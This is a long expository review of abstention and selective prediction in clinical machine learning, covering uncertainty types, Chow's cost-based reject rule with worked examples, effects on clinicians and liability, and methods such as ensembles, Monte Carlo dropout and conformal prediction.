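# Abstention in clinical machine learning: the case for withholding uncertain predictions, and its effects on patient safety

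## What it means for a clinical system to abstain

Clinical prediction models use facts such as age, blood pressure and test results to estimate the probability that a patient has a disease or will suffer some event. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe a model that puts one heart attack patient's risk of dying within 30 days at 24%. They built the model on the records of only 500 patients, 35 of whom died. When they rebuilt it 10,000 times on resampled versions of those records, the estimates for this patient ranged from about 8% to about 58%, even leaving out the most extreme 5%. A doctor might well treat a patient differently at 8% than at 58%. The system can report 24% anyway, or it can abstain by giving no score.

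A clinical system abstains when it withholds a prediction that is too uncertain, and defers when it also passes the decision to a clinician. Selective prediction is the general method of letting a model answer some cases and abstain on the rest. Most clinical models instead return an answer for every patient.

### From a probability to a decision

Using a predicted probability to make a decision requires a threshold. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 5% or more. The model's equation, applied in the usual way, gives 5.1%, so he would have the biopsy. But the numbers in the equation are estimates, and averaging over the range of values that the data support gives 4.7%, so he would not. This small difference changes the decision only because his estimated risk is so close to the threshold.

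Any threshold misclassifies some patients. The false negative rate is the share of patients with a condition whom the decision-maker misses or leaves untreated. If 100 patients have pneumonia and 30 of them get no antibiotics, the rate is 30%. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the condition who are diagnosed or treated anyway. If 40 of 100 patients with healthy hearts receive drugs for heart failure, the rate is 40%. Both rates can describe a model, a doctor, or a doctor working with a model. The errors that affect patients are those in the final decision, which the doctor usually makes.

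A model is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of patients with a stated risk of 20%, about 20% should turn out to have the condition. Riley and colleagues show that a model of breast cancer recurrence was poorly calibrated on a new group of patients. Among those with a stated five-year risk of 20%, the actual risk was somewhere between 25% and 45%.

Even if the model had passed the calibration check, it could still have been unreliable for individual patients, because calibration is measured across groups. Predictive uncertainty is how unreliable a model's output is for a particular patient.

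### Two patients at risk of heart disease

In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) argue for abstention and illustrate predictive uncertainty with two people from a public heart disease dataset. They created 1,000 new datasets by bootstrapping, which means picking patients from the original at random with repeats allowed. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to each dataset and collected the 1,000 risk estimates for each person. The average risk was 55% for patient 1 and 65% for patient 2. The standard deviations were 7.6% and 15.3%, so patient 2's estimate varied about twice as much depending on who was in the data. Kompa and colleagues would want more information about patient 2 before any decision.

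One sentence in their article describes patient 1's estimates as more dispersed than patient 2's. That looks like a slip, since the standard deviations, the figure caption and the advice to flag patient 2 all indicate that the prediction for patient 2 is less certain.

A patient's estimates can be widely spread and still mostly support the same decision. Suppose treatment begins at 50%. If both sets of estimates are roughly bell-shaped, about a quarter of patient 1's fall below the threshold but only about a sixth of patient 2's, because patient 2's average is further from it. A rule that abstains on wide spreads would withhold patient 2's score, while one that abstains when the models disagree about treatment would withhold patient 1's first. To measure this disagreement, Riley and colleagues suggest calculating how much of a patient's distribution falls on each side of the threshold. If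 the split is something like 60 to 40, they suggest that clinicians consider gathering more information.

Kompa and colleagues also treat a probability near 50% as a sign of low confidence, even when the models agree on it. If all 1,000 models predicted 50%, the doctor would still have to guess the outcome.

### Missing knowledge and chance

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge that more information could supply, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness that would remain. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure of both, but can look up only the word in advance. Two patients with the same age, scans and blood results may fare differently, and this uncertainty is aleatoric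 for a model that uses only those facts, because it cannot tell the patients apart. The wide range around the 24% risk after a heart attack was epistemic, because 500 patients were too few to learn from.

The usual advice is that epistemic uncertainty calls for another test and aleatoric uncertainty for a judgement. *CURE-AI* (Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha, 2026) proposes a design that nobody has yet tried in practice, and illustrates this advice with a hypothetical patient. The patient is 65, has type 2 diabetes and kidney disease, and arrives at hospital mildly confused. The system computes a high probability of raised blood sugar, but the glucose monitor has not synced and a blood panel is missing, so it abstains and requests both. Once the record is complete, the system predicts how the patient's blood sugar will respond to a given dose of insulin. The prediction still varies widely and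 further tests would not narrow it, so the clinician has to accept the variability and choose the dose. According to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, most systems in use could not support this distinction because they combine both kinds of uncertainty into a single confidence score.

The advice to collect "more data" is ambiguous, because it can mean more patients in the training set or more measurements of the patient being assessed. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty together, says that more patients reduce epistemic uncertainty, while more measurements per patient reduce aleatoric uncertainty and can even increase epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with an example in which two classes overlap on one measurement but separate cleanly once a second is available, so the apparent randomness was due to a missing test.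 Not all medical writers classify the remedies this way. *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare* (Loftus, Shickel and colleagues, 2022), a review of 30 studies, lists extra measurements among the possible remedies for epistemic uncertainty.

Whether uncertainty is labelled epistemic therefore depends on what the model measures, and a clinician probably does better to ask whether any information obtainable today would change the prediction. If the model lacks a blood result that it normally uses, the answer is yes. If the patient has a condition that was rare in the training data, the uncertainty is epistemic under any definition, but no blood test will make up for the missing training examples, so this case also needs a clinician's judgement.

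Even a much larger training set reduces the uncertainty in a patient's estimate less than the definition suggests. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained tens of thousands of models on synthetic records, generated from real ones, to estimate whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. They applied every model to the same 100 real patients. When only the random sample of training patients varied, increasing its size from 400 to 10,000 cut the average 95% range of estimates for a patient from 22 percentage points to 4. They then also varied the type of model, the way of measuring the tumour and the hospital that supplied the data, which made 59,400 models at each sample size. The range now averaged 39 points even with 10,000 training patients, and for one patient it was 99 points. With a 10% threshold for surgery, an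 average of 11% of the models disagreed with the majority about whether to operate on a given patient. As a group, the models still separated malignant from benign tumours well and their calibration was about the same as before, so the standard checks did not reveal this disagreement.

Some of that spread came from differences between hospitals in Leuven, Rome and Malmö. Dataset shift is a difference between a model's training data and the patients it is used on, as when a hospital in Rome adopts a model from Leuven. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that more data from the same source may never help with such a gap. The proof uses two groups of cases, one in which every outcome is a fair coin toss and one in which a single hidden fact fixes the outcome. A model trained only on the first group learns nothing about the second, however many cases it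 sees, while one example from the second group would remove all uncertainty about that group. A model trained only on adults may be in a similar position when the patient is a child.

### How much a system answers, and how well

Two numbers describe a system that abstains. Coverage is the share of cases on which it gives an answer, and selective risk is its error rate on only those cases. A program that reads 800 of 1,000 chest X-rays and gets 40 of the 800 wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 5%. A stricter rule for answering normally lowers both. Neither number includes the other 200 patients, whose safety depends on what the radiologists do next. (In conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible diagnoses, "coverage" means something else: how often the set contains the true one.)

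Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, report real figures, though from wildlife conservation. Their system sorted photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti by whether they showed an animal, and deferred on 1,297 of about 150,000. Its accuracy was 97.8% on the photographs it kept and only 57.7% on those it deferred, so the rule was picking out hard cases. Still, about six in seven of the model's errors were on photographs it kept, because an error rate of 2.2% on nearly 149,000 photographs comes to about 3,300 mistakes, against roughly 550 among the deferred ones.

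### Four designs that share a name

People use "abstention" for at least four designs, and the effects on patient safety differ between them.

A system can show its uncertainty and still answer. The CRASH calculator for head injuries, for example, gives a hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability at six months, with a range of 47.7% to 69.3%. Kompa and colleagues count this as abstention, although nothing is withheld, because for them the point of abstaining is to prompt human review. The danger is automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in which clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases. Showing a range may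 make people more careful, but they can still follow a wrong estimate.

Another design hides the output and tells the user it has done so. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with clinicians who used written case descriptions to decide how to treat hospital patients with sudden breathing failure. A model scored three possible causes, and when a score was likely to mislead, the screen instead read "the model defers to you". This removed the misleading score, but the clinicians reacted to the message by omitting needed treatments more often than they did with no AI involved.

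Hiding the output silently avoids sending that message, provided that nobody was expecting an output. If a system issues an alert only when it detects a problem, as an alarm for deteriorating patients does, a nurse cannot tell an abstention from an all-clear. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes automation bias as both following bad advice and failing to act because no prompt came, and silent abstention makes the second more likely.

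Bondi and colleagues compared these ways of presenting a deferral. They showed 198 volunteers photographs on which the model had deferred, half of which it would have got wrong. Accuracy was highest, at 61.9%, when the screen announced the deferral and hid the prediction. It was 58.4% when the screen showed neither the deferral nor the prediction, and the published averages imply about 59% when it showed both. Accuracy was lowest, at about 56%, when the screen showed only the prediction, and in that case it fell to 41.9% on photographs the model had misjudged, which is worse than guessing. The volunteers were members of the public looking for animals, and Bondi and colleagues doubt that the pattern would hold for other tasks or for experts. The volunteers also had to label every photograph, so the experiment could not test what happens when someone takes the absence of a prediction to mean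 that nothing is wrong.

In the remaining design, the system decides the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to people. In breast screening this is called decision referral. Software labels the scans it is confident about, and radiologists read the others. The Serengeti system worked in the same way. If its score fell between two cut-offs, a person looked at the photograph, and otherwise the model's answer stood. Bondi and colleagues estimate that this would reduce a month's human work from about 302 hours to 3. Automation bias no longer matters for most cases, but only because no person reviews them, and selective risk becomes the actual error rate for those cases. Missing a gazelle does little harm, but in a screening programme, no radiologist would see a cancer on a scan that the software had confidently labelled normal.

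## The safety argument for abstaining and the costs it must weigh

The safety argument for abstention has four premises:

1. Every clinical model is wrong about some patients.
2. The model's uncertainty gives partial warning of which patients those are.
3. Clinicians who see a wrong output often follow it.
4. Someone else, usually a clinician, would do better on the uncertain cases.

If all four are true, withholding the uncertain predictions prevents harm.

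Begoli, Bhattacharya and Kusnezov (2019), in *The need for uncertainty quantification in machine-assisted medical decision making*, attributed the slow adoption of medical AI mainly to people's reluctance to delegate decisions to a machine when patient safety is at stake. They called for a formal discipline of measuring uncertainty. Kompa and colleagues went further, arguing that models should be able to abstain. They pointed out that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016, for detecting eye disease, skin cancer, pneumonia and tuberculosis, had no way to do so. Grote (2021), in *Trustworthy medical AI systems need to know when they don't know*, described the physician's side of the same problem, which is knowing when to trust an algorithm's decision.

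Newer versions of the argument often concern large language models, which DeBonis, in *Can AI Say "I Don't Know"?*, says do not express uncertainty by default. Sikora, Celi and Abdulnour made the case in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in May 2026. According to Monnerat, in *Can AI Say "I Don't Know" in Clinical Medicine?*, they advise hospitals to accept that "I don't know" may be the correct output, and to decide who reviews the flagged cases and how fast. MIT News' *How to create "humble" AI* describes a design with a similar aim. One module scores the model's certainty, and if the model's confidence exceeds what the evidence supports, the system pauses and requests particular tests or recommends a specialist.

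Celi is also the senior author of the MIT work and a co-author of *Beyond overconfidence*, which attributes overreliance to systems that cannot express uncertainty. Cajas Ordóñez is the lead author of both. The three publications are therefore closer to one group's position than to three independent arguments. The MIT team is still building its design into working systems, so nobody yet knows whether it helps patients.

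### How well the premises hold up

Models make mistakes. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) cites research in which widely used hospital models missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. Monnerat mentions a test on 300 case descriptions in which language models accepted a false detail 50% to 82% of the time. Better models make fewer mistakes. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports that AI can already match or exceed doctors at diagnosis from written cases and health records. But a model that outperforms doctors on average can still be wrong about a particular patient.

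It is less clear whether uncertainty warns of these mistakes. When models disagree about a patient, as those for ovarian tumours did, they cannot all be right, so their disagreement is a useful warning. *Analyzing the role of model uncertainty for electronic health records* (Dusenberry and colleagues, 2020) notes that neural networks can disagree even if they differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices made in training. Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues call for clinical tools to report uncertainty for each person in *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient*.

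Agreement among networks is weaker evidence, because networks trained on the same records can share a mistake. Kompa and colleagues expect software that locates organs on a scan to report high uncertainty for a patient with situs inversus, whose organs are mirrored. If the software mislocates an organ but reports high confidence, an abstention rule based on that confidence will not stop the error. Massachusetts General Hospital (2023) calls an error an "unsafe prediction failure" when the system does not convey any lack of confidence.

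Language models may have a related weakness. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes a test of several models on 29 case descriptions. The models were good at naming the final diagnosis but consistently poor at listing the alternatives and keeping them in view. A doctor who sees only one diagnosis has little reason to suspect the model is wrong.

The evidence that people follow wrong outputs is stronger. Grote cites studies in which novice physicians, unable to judge whether an algorithm was trustworthy, relied on it too much and were misled. MIT News reports that intensive-care physicians have deferred to systems they thought reliable, even against their own intuition. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that the software "will never say that it doesn't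 know". If the software decides cases alone, the argument for abstaining does not depend on people following wrong outputs.

The most disputed premise of the argument for abstaining is that a clinician would do better than the model. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* summarises a JAMA article co-written by the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel. They argue that AI already outperforms physicians at diagnosis, prescribing and managing chronic disease, and that keeping humans involved may make results worse. If AI were better on every kind of case, deferring to a doctor would do harm, and a system should pause only to get more information.

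A model that is more accurate than doctors on average may still do worse than them on the cases where it is least reliable. Berz cites a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses on 2,100 realistic case descriptions. Groups of AI systems were more accurate than 85% of the doctors, but groups that combined humans and AI were more accurate still, because the two made different mistakes. However, the study pooled opinions rather than handing cases over to doctors, so it doesn't show whether a model's uncertainty would identify the cases on which doctors do better.

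### When a referral costs less than an answer

Even if all four premises hold, a system needs a rule for how much uncertainty should make it abstain. Chow derived one in a 1957 paper on machines that recognise printed characters, and returned to it in 1970. The best-known form of the rule treats all mistakes as equally bad. A medical version needs a separate penalty for each type of error, because a missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary biopsy.

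Let p be the probability that a patient has the disease. Let c_FN be the cost of a false negative, c_FP the cost of a false positive and d the cost of a referral. If the system answers "no disease", it is wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is p × c_FN. If it answers "disease", it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. A referral costs d in either case. Referral is the cheapest option when d is smaller than both of the other costs:

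- d < p × c_FN, which means that p > d/c_FN
- d < (1 − p) × c_FP, which means that p < 1 − d/c_FP

The system should therefore abstain when p lies between d/c_FN and 1 − d/c_FP.

Suppose a missed case costs 10, a false alarm 1 and a referral 0.5. The band then runs from 0.5/10, or 5%, to 1 − 0.5/1, or 50%. Here are the expected costs for five patients:

| Probability of disease | Answer "no disease" | Answer "disease" | Refer | Cheapest |
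|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.5 | "No disease" |
| 7% | 0.7 | 0.93 | 0.5 | Refer |
| 30% | 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Refer |
| 50% | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | "Disease" or refer |
| 70% | 7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | "Disease" |

The patient at 7% probably does not have the disease, but missing it would do so much harm that the system should refer the case. At 50%, both answers are equally likely to be right, but the system can answer "disease" because a false alarm does little harm. If referral were impossible, the system should switch from "no disease" to "disease" at about 9%, where the expected harm of the two answers is equal. The abstention band therefore surrounds 9% and is not centred on 50%.

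Kompa and colleagues give a simpler formula, which assigns a loss of 1 to any error and a loss of α to abstaining. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the model then abstains when the predicted probability of disease is between α and 1 − α, a range centred on 50%. This suits problems in which both kinds of error are equally bad, which is rare in medicine.

One objection to abstention is that referrals take up clinicians' time and delay care. In Chow's rule, these burdens are part of d, and raising d narrows the abstention band. If the wait for a specialist raises d to 0.8, the system should abstain only at probabilities between 8% and 20%. If d is above about 0.91, the system should never abstain, because one of the two answers always has a lower expected loss than a referral. A condition that worsens by the hour, such as sepsis, therefore calls for fewer referrals than a slow-growing tumour, unless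 someone can review the case immediately.

Developers often instead choose a target, such as an error rate of 2% on the cases answered, and let the system abstain as often as it must to meet it. Kompa and colleagues note that such a rule can be converted into one based on costs, and vice versa. A developer who picks an error target has therefore also decided how much a referral counts against an error, perhaps without consulting the clinicians who will do the extra work.

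The calculation also depends on good calibration. If a model estimates a 4% risk when the true risk is 8%, it will predict "no disease" at an expected loss of 0.8, although the loss from a referral would have been 0.5. Chow's rule also treats a firm estimate of 24% the same as the heart attack patient's very uncertain 24%, because the expected losses depend only on the average. A wide spread around the estimate still matters in practice, because someone with other information may be able to improve on it.

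A more serious problem is that d, the expected loss from a referral, varies between patients because it must include the clinician's mistakes. Suppose that the clinician's time adds a loss of 0.1, and that the clinician misses 20% of patients with the disease and raises a false alarm for 10% of those without it. For the patient with a 30% chance of disease, the expected loss from a referral is 0.1 for time, 0.6 for possible misses and 0.07 for possible false alarms. The total is 0.77, so it is better for the system to answer "disease", which has an expected loss of 0.7. For the patient with a 7% chance, the expected loss from a referral is about 0.33, and referral is still the best choice. A referral rule therefore needs data on clinicians as well as on the model.

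### The same model in two hospitals

An invented example shows how much the clinicians matter. A model assesses 1,000 patients and makes 100 errors. With an abstention rule, it makes predictions for only 800 of them, with 32 errors, and leaves clinicians the other 200, on whom it would have made 68. Coverage is 80% and selective risk is 4%. Two hospitals adopt the model. At each, clinicians working alone would make 80 errors on the same 1,000 patients, but the patients they got wrong would differ between the hospitals.

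| | Model's errors | Clinicians' errors, Hospital A | Clinicians' errors, Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 patients the model keeps | 32 | 40 | 20 |
| 200 patients it hands over | 68 | 40 | 60 |
| All 1,000 patients | 100 | 80 | 80 |

The team's total is the model's errors on the 800 patients plus the clinicians' errors on the 200. In Hospital A the total is 32 + 40, or 72 errors, fewer than either the model or the clinicians would make alone. In Hospital B it is 32 + 60, or 92. Hospital B would have done better to leave all the patients to its clinicians, even though the model and its selective risk are the same in both hospitals.

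Clinicians see the 200 patients the model hands over either way, so the team beats clinicians alone only if the model makes fewer errors than they would on the 800 patients it keeps. The team beats the model alone only if clinicians make fewer errors than the model on the 200 it hands over. Clinicians at both hospitals do, with 40 and 60 errors against the model's 68, but only at Hospital A does the model make fewer errors than clinicians would on the patients it keeps.

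Abstention can make a model safer but still not safe enough to adopt. A hospital that already runs the model on every patient has good reason to add the abstention rule, which prevents 28 errors in Hospital A and eight in Hospital B. A hospital that relies on its clinicians needs to know how they perform on the easy cases before it adopts the model, and a report on the model alone will not include that.

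Counting errors can also hide harm, because some errors are worse than others. Suppose that 10 of the model's 32 errors in Hospital A are missed cases, while clinicians would have made 40 errors on the same patients but missed only four cases. If a miss counts as 10 units of harm and a false alarm as 1, the model's errors add up to 122 units and the clinicians' would have added up to 76, so the team does more harm than clinicians alone despite making fewer errors.

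The example assumes that clinicians perform equally well on the 200 patients whether or not the model has processed them first. They might do better with fewer cases and more time for each, or tire if every case is hard. They may also respond to the abstention itself, as clinicians did in the study by Jabbour and colleagues.

If clinicians normally see the model's output for every patient, withholding some outputs also deprives them of correct predictions. Of the 200 predictions that the rule withholds, 68 are wrong and 132 are right. Suppose the correct ones would have prevented 20 mistakes and the wrong ones would have caused 15. Withholding all 200 would then add five errors. Abstaining therefore improves safety only if the wrong predictions it withholds would have done more harm than the correct ones would have prevented. Evidence that people follow wrong outputs is not enough to establish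 this.

### When no clinician is available

At ten minutes per patient, the 200 referrals take about 33 hours. A hospital where clinicians used to assess all 1,000 patients saves about 133 hours. A hospital that used to run the model alone needs about 33 more hours of clinicians' time, and if it lacks the staff, each additional referral lengthens the wait for everyone else. The harm from each referral then grows with the number of referrals, so an abstention rule that works in a well-staffed hospital may refer too many patients for a small clinic.

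Sometimes nobody is available to take the case, as in eye screening when the software returns no result and the nearest specialist is far away. If the patient then goes untreated, abstaining costs p × c_FN, the same as answering "no disease". For the patient with a 30% chance of disease, that cost is 3, while answering "disease" would have cost 0.7. Abstaining cannot cost less than the better of the two answers under these conditions.

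A system in such a clinic would usually do better to give its best answer with a clear warning, which Kompa and colleagues would still count as abstaining. If the patient is so unlike the training data that the predicted probability means little, a warning is not enough, and the clinic needs a fixed procedure that does not depend on the model, such as a transfer or a repeat test. Zikos and colleagues list following a set protocol and reassessing the patient later as possible responses to uncertainty, so the clinic has options other than referral to a specialist.

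Abstentions may also be most frequent where clinicians are scarcest. MIT News notes that people in rural areas are often missing from the records used to train models, because they have less access to care. A system that works as intended should assign higher uncertainty to its predictions for these patients and abstain more often. A rule that looks cautious on national average could then leave rural patients with fewer predictions and longer waits.

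### How abstaining can flatter a model

A developer can lower a model's reported error rate by making it abstain more, without improving the model. Suppose the developer of the model in Hospital A widens the abstention band until the model makes predictions for only 500 patients and gets five wrong. The reported error rate falls from 4% to 1%, but clinicians now have 500 patients to assess instead of 200. If they make 35 errors on the 300 extra patients, where the model would have made 27, the team's total rises from 72 to 80, the same number clinicians would have made without the model.

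Publishing coverage alongside selective risk would reveal the extra referrals, but detecting the rise in errors would require counting the clinicians' errors as well as the model's. CancerConnect suggests that health systems track how often an AI system expresses uncertainty and compare this with its accuracy and with patient outcomes. Outcomes matter most here because they include the patients the model referred to clinicians.

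Overall accuracy can also mislead buyers. Mass General Research Institute's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision-Making* describes a method, published in February 2026, that identifies a "gray zone" of cases that need human review. The researchers applied it to two cancer-screening algorithms cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. Under the strictest safety requirements, the algorithm with the better performance figures was less safe. This is probably because overall figures average over all patients, while safe automation depends on how often the model is wrong when it is confident.

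### Who is responsible for a deferred case

Abstention moves the hardest cases to clinicians, who may reasonably ask whether they also take on the blame. Berz examines liability for medical AI in English law, where the doctor remains legally accountable for the decision. The legal test is whether the doctor's choice was reasonable, not whether it turned out to be right. Under the *Bolam* case of 1957, doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. Since *Bolitho* in 1997, that opinion must also have a logical basis.

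Courts applying the standard consider the size of the risk, the seriousness of the possible harm, the burden of precautions and the social value of the activity. Chow's rule uses similar quantities, although Berz stresses that courts treat them as a guide to judgement, not a formula. Courts have also questioned decisions not to use an available diagnostic technology when even a small chance of serious harm made it illogical not to refer the patient. The patient at 7% is in that position, and a system that answered "no disease" to save a specialist's time might be hard to defend.

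Once a system defers, the clinician makes the decision and the ordinary standard applies. The deferral does not make the clinician responsible for having the right answer to a case that may have no clear one, but it may affect what counts as reasonable. Berz notes that a departure from established protocol calls for an explanation. If hospital protocol requires a full review of every deferred case, a doctor who sends the patient home after a glance will probably have to explain why.

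Clinicians do not usually choose the abstention threshold or decide how many colleagues are on duty to take referrals. Berz proposes moving part of the burden of justification from individual clinicians to those who design, approve and endorse AI systems. Applied to abstention, this would mean that the doctor answers for the deferred patient's care, while the developer and hospital answer for the threshold and for how quickly someone reviews the case. It would be unfair to blame a doctor for a four-hour delay caused by the hospital's choice of threshold.

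Parsons and Rodman, two physicians whose commentary UVA Research News describes, hold that the clinician's lasting role is "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty". In their view, a clinician owns that risk only if they still reason about the decision and have a stake in the outcome. A doctor with ten minutes and the patient's full record can do both for a deferred case. A doctor clearing a queue of 200 at a minute each probably cannot, and no clinician does both for the 800 patients the software handles alone. If the model wrongly clears one of those 800, no clinician made that decision, so responsibility has to rest with whoever allowed the software to work unsupervised.

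Clinicians can also take responsibility for a deferred case more easily if the system gives a reason for deferring. Bioethics Today's *Computer Says: I Don't Know?* suggests that a system could notify clinicians when it lacks the patient data needed to justify a course of action. A doctor who learns that a blood result is missing can order the test without first having to work out why the system deferred.

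Hospitals have a legal reason to record when the system abstained, what the clinician saw and who took over the case. Berz argues that courts may draw adverse inferences when a party fails to preserve or disclose information under its control. If a patient comes to harm after a deferral and the hospital cannot produce these records, a court could hold that against it.

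## How a system decides that a case is too uncertain

Chow's rule takes the probability of disease as given, but a system also has to judge how reliable that probability is for a particular patient. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two reasons for abstaining. The case may be ambiguous, meaning that it fits more than one diagnosis, as when a shadow on a chest X-ray could be pneumonia or fluid from a failing heart, or it may be novel, meaning that the training data contained few patients like it. Most methods detect one better than the other.

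### The model's own probability

A neural network that classifies scans computes a raw score for each diagnosis. A formula called softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which people usually read as probabilities. The simplest rule is to answer if the highest probability reaches a threshold, such as 90%, and otherwise abstain. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) treats this as the standard baseline for predicting a classifier's failures.

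When there are only two possible answers, developers can set two cut-offs on the probability of disease, as *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes. The 5% and 50% in the earlier cost example are such cut-offs.

More elaborate designs do not always beat the softmax threshold. According to *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), SelectiveNet, introduced in 2019, was the first network built specifically to abstain. It learns to classify and to reject cases at the same time. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) describes later work that trains such networks, discards the part that learned when to reject, and uses the softmax threshold instead.

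The highest probability is mainly useful for detecting ambiguity among the diagnoses a network was trained to recognise. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the network divides them among those diagnoses even when the correct one is not among them. It may give 97% to a common tumour when the scan shows a rare one that was never in its training data, and a threshold below 97% would not prevent that error.

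The probabilities can also be consistently too high or too low. The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by the same number before applying softmax. If the raw scores for two diagnoses are 2 and 0, softmax gives the first diagnosis 88%. Dividing both scores by 2 lowers this to 73%. In a study of brain tumour scans, *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), the probabilities were slightly too low. Temperature scaling raised them, which reduced the average gap between predicted probability and observed accuracy from about 7 percentage points to about 2.

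When a model chooses between two diagnoses, temperature scaling never changes the order of patients from most to least certain, so a hospital that refers the least certain 10% will refer the same people before and after scaling. Scaling matters when the threshold is set by weighing the harm of errors against the burden of referrals, because a predicted risk of 5% then has to match an actual risk of 5%.

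### Disagreement among models

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, like the 1,000 heart disease models described earlier. A developer might train five neural networks on the same records from different random starting points, then measure how much their predictions differ for each new patient.

Training several large networks takes a lot of computation. Monte Carlo dropout instead gets a spread of predictions from one network by switching off a different random selection of its internal units for each of many predictions. Kompa and colleagues note that dropout began as an ad hoc modification. Researchers later showed that, under certain assumptions, it approximates a Bayesian calculation, which averages over many possible models and gives more weight to those that the data support. Monte Carlo dropout was the most common method among the 30 healthcare studies that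 Loftus and colleagues reviewed, although they found no consensus on which method is best.

The way a developer summarises the runs affects which patients the system refers. Suppose five runs put one patient's risk at 48%, 50%, 50%, 50% and 52%, and another's at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Both average 50%, but the standard deviations are about 1 point and 28 points. A rule based on spread would refer only the second patient. A rule based on the entropy of the average, which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%, would treat the two alike and could refer both. A wide spread is a sign of missing knowledge, but entropy is also high when the runs agree that the risk is near 50%.

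The brain tumour study used entropy to measure uncertainty. When the system abstained on the most uncertain 5% of scans, it was right on about 98% of the rest. A method that needed less computation, in which the network produced a confidence score in a single run, had failed on the same task. Other studies of the same family of public datasets report accuracies of 98% to 99% without abstaining, but they split the data by image rather than by patient, so scans of one person could appear in both training and testing.

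Networks trained on the same records can agree on a mistake. Monte Carlo dropout may be more prone to this than an ensemble, because all its runs come from one trained network. If that network has learned to treat a hospital's scanner label as a sign of disease, most of the runs will probably make the same error.

### Patients unlike the training data

A novelty detector estimates how unusual the patient is, without considering the diagnosis. A simple one measures the distance between the new patient's data and the most similar training records. Some models have a measure of distance built in. In a Gaussian process, for example, the uncertainty of a prediction normally grows as the patient gets further from the training data, but Kompa and colleagues warn that the method works poorly with large datasets.

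*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains how to set the cut-off. The developer calculates a strangeness score for each patient in a sample of ordinary patients who were not in the training data. With 99 such patients and a false-alarm limit of 5%, the detector flags anyone whose score is above the 95th smallest. On average, it will flag no more than 5% of ordinary patients.

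The limit applies only to false alarms. The score determines how many unusual patients the detector catches. A score based on overall brightness would flag an overexposed X-ray but might miss a normally exposed X-ray of a child, even if the model had trained only on adults.

Unusual patients are not always hard to diagnose. A 100-year-old with an obvious fracture may be older than anyone in the training data, while a 60-year-old with ordinary measurements may be impossible to diagnose. A novelty detector would wrongly refer the first patient and not the second, so it works best alongside a probability threshold. The sepsis alert COMPOSER checks for unfamiliar patients and labels them indeterminate.

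### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible diagnoses, works with any model, including a badly calibrated one. Suppose a model distinguishes pneumonia from heart failure and the developer accepts sets that miss the true diagnosis 10% of the time. In the version that Angelopoulos and Bates introduce first, the steps are:

1. Collect 99 calibration patients who have confirmed diagnoses and were not in the training data.
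2. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true diagnosis. If the model gave a pneumonia patient an 80% chance of pneumonia, the score is 0.2.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off, because (99 + 1) × 90% = 90.
4. For a new patient, calculate 1 minus the probability of each diagnosis, and put the diagnosis in the set if the result is no higher than the cut-off.

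The system answers if the set contains exactly one of the two diagnoses and defers if it contains both or neither. With a cut-off of 0.6, a diagnosis needs a probability of at least 40% to enter the set. With a cut-off of 0.3, which would come from a more accurate model, it needs at least 70%.

| Model's probabilities | Set with a cut-off of 0.6 | Set with a cut-off of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia 85%, heart failure 15% | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
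| Pneumonia 65%, heart failure 35% | Pneumonia | Neither, so defer |
| Pneumonia 55%, heart failure 45% | Both, so defer | Neither, so defer |

The guarantee follows from counting. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, the score for that patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which would put the true diagnosis in the set.

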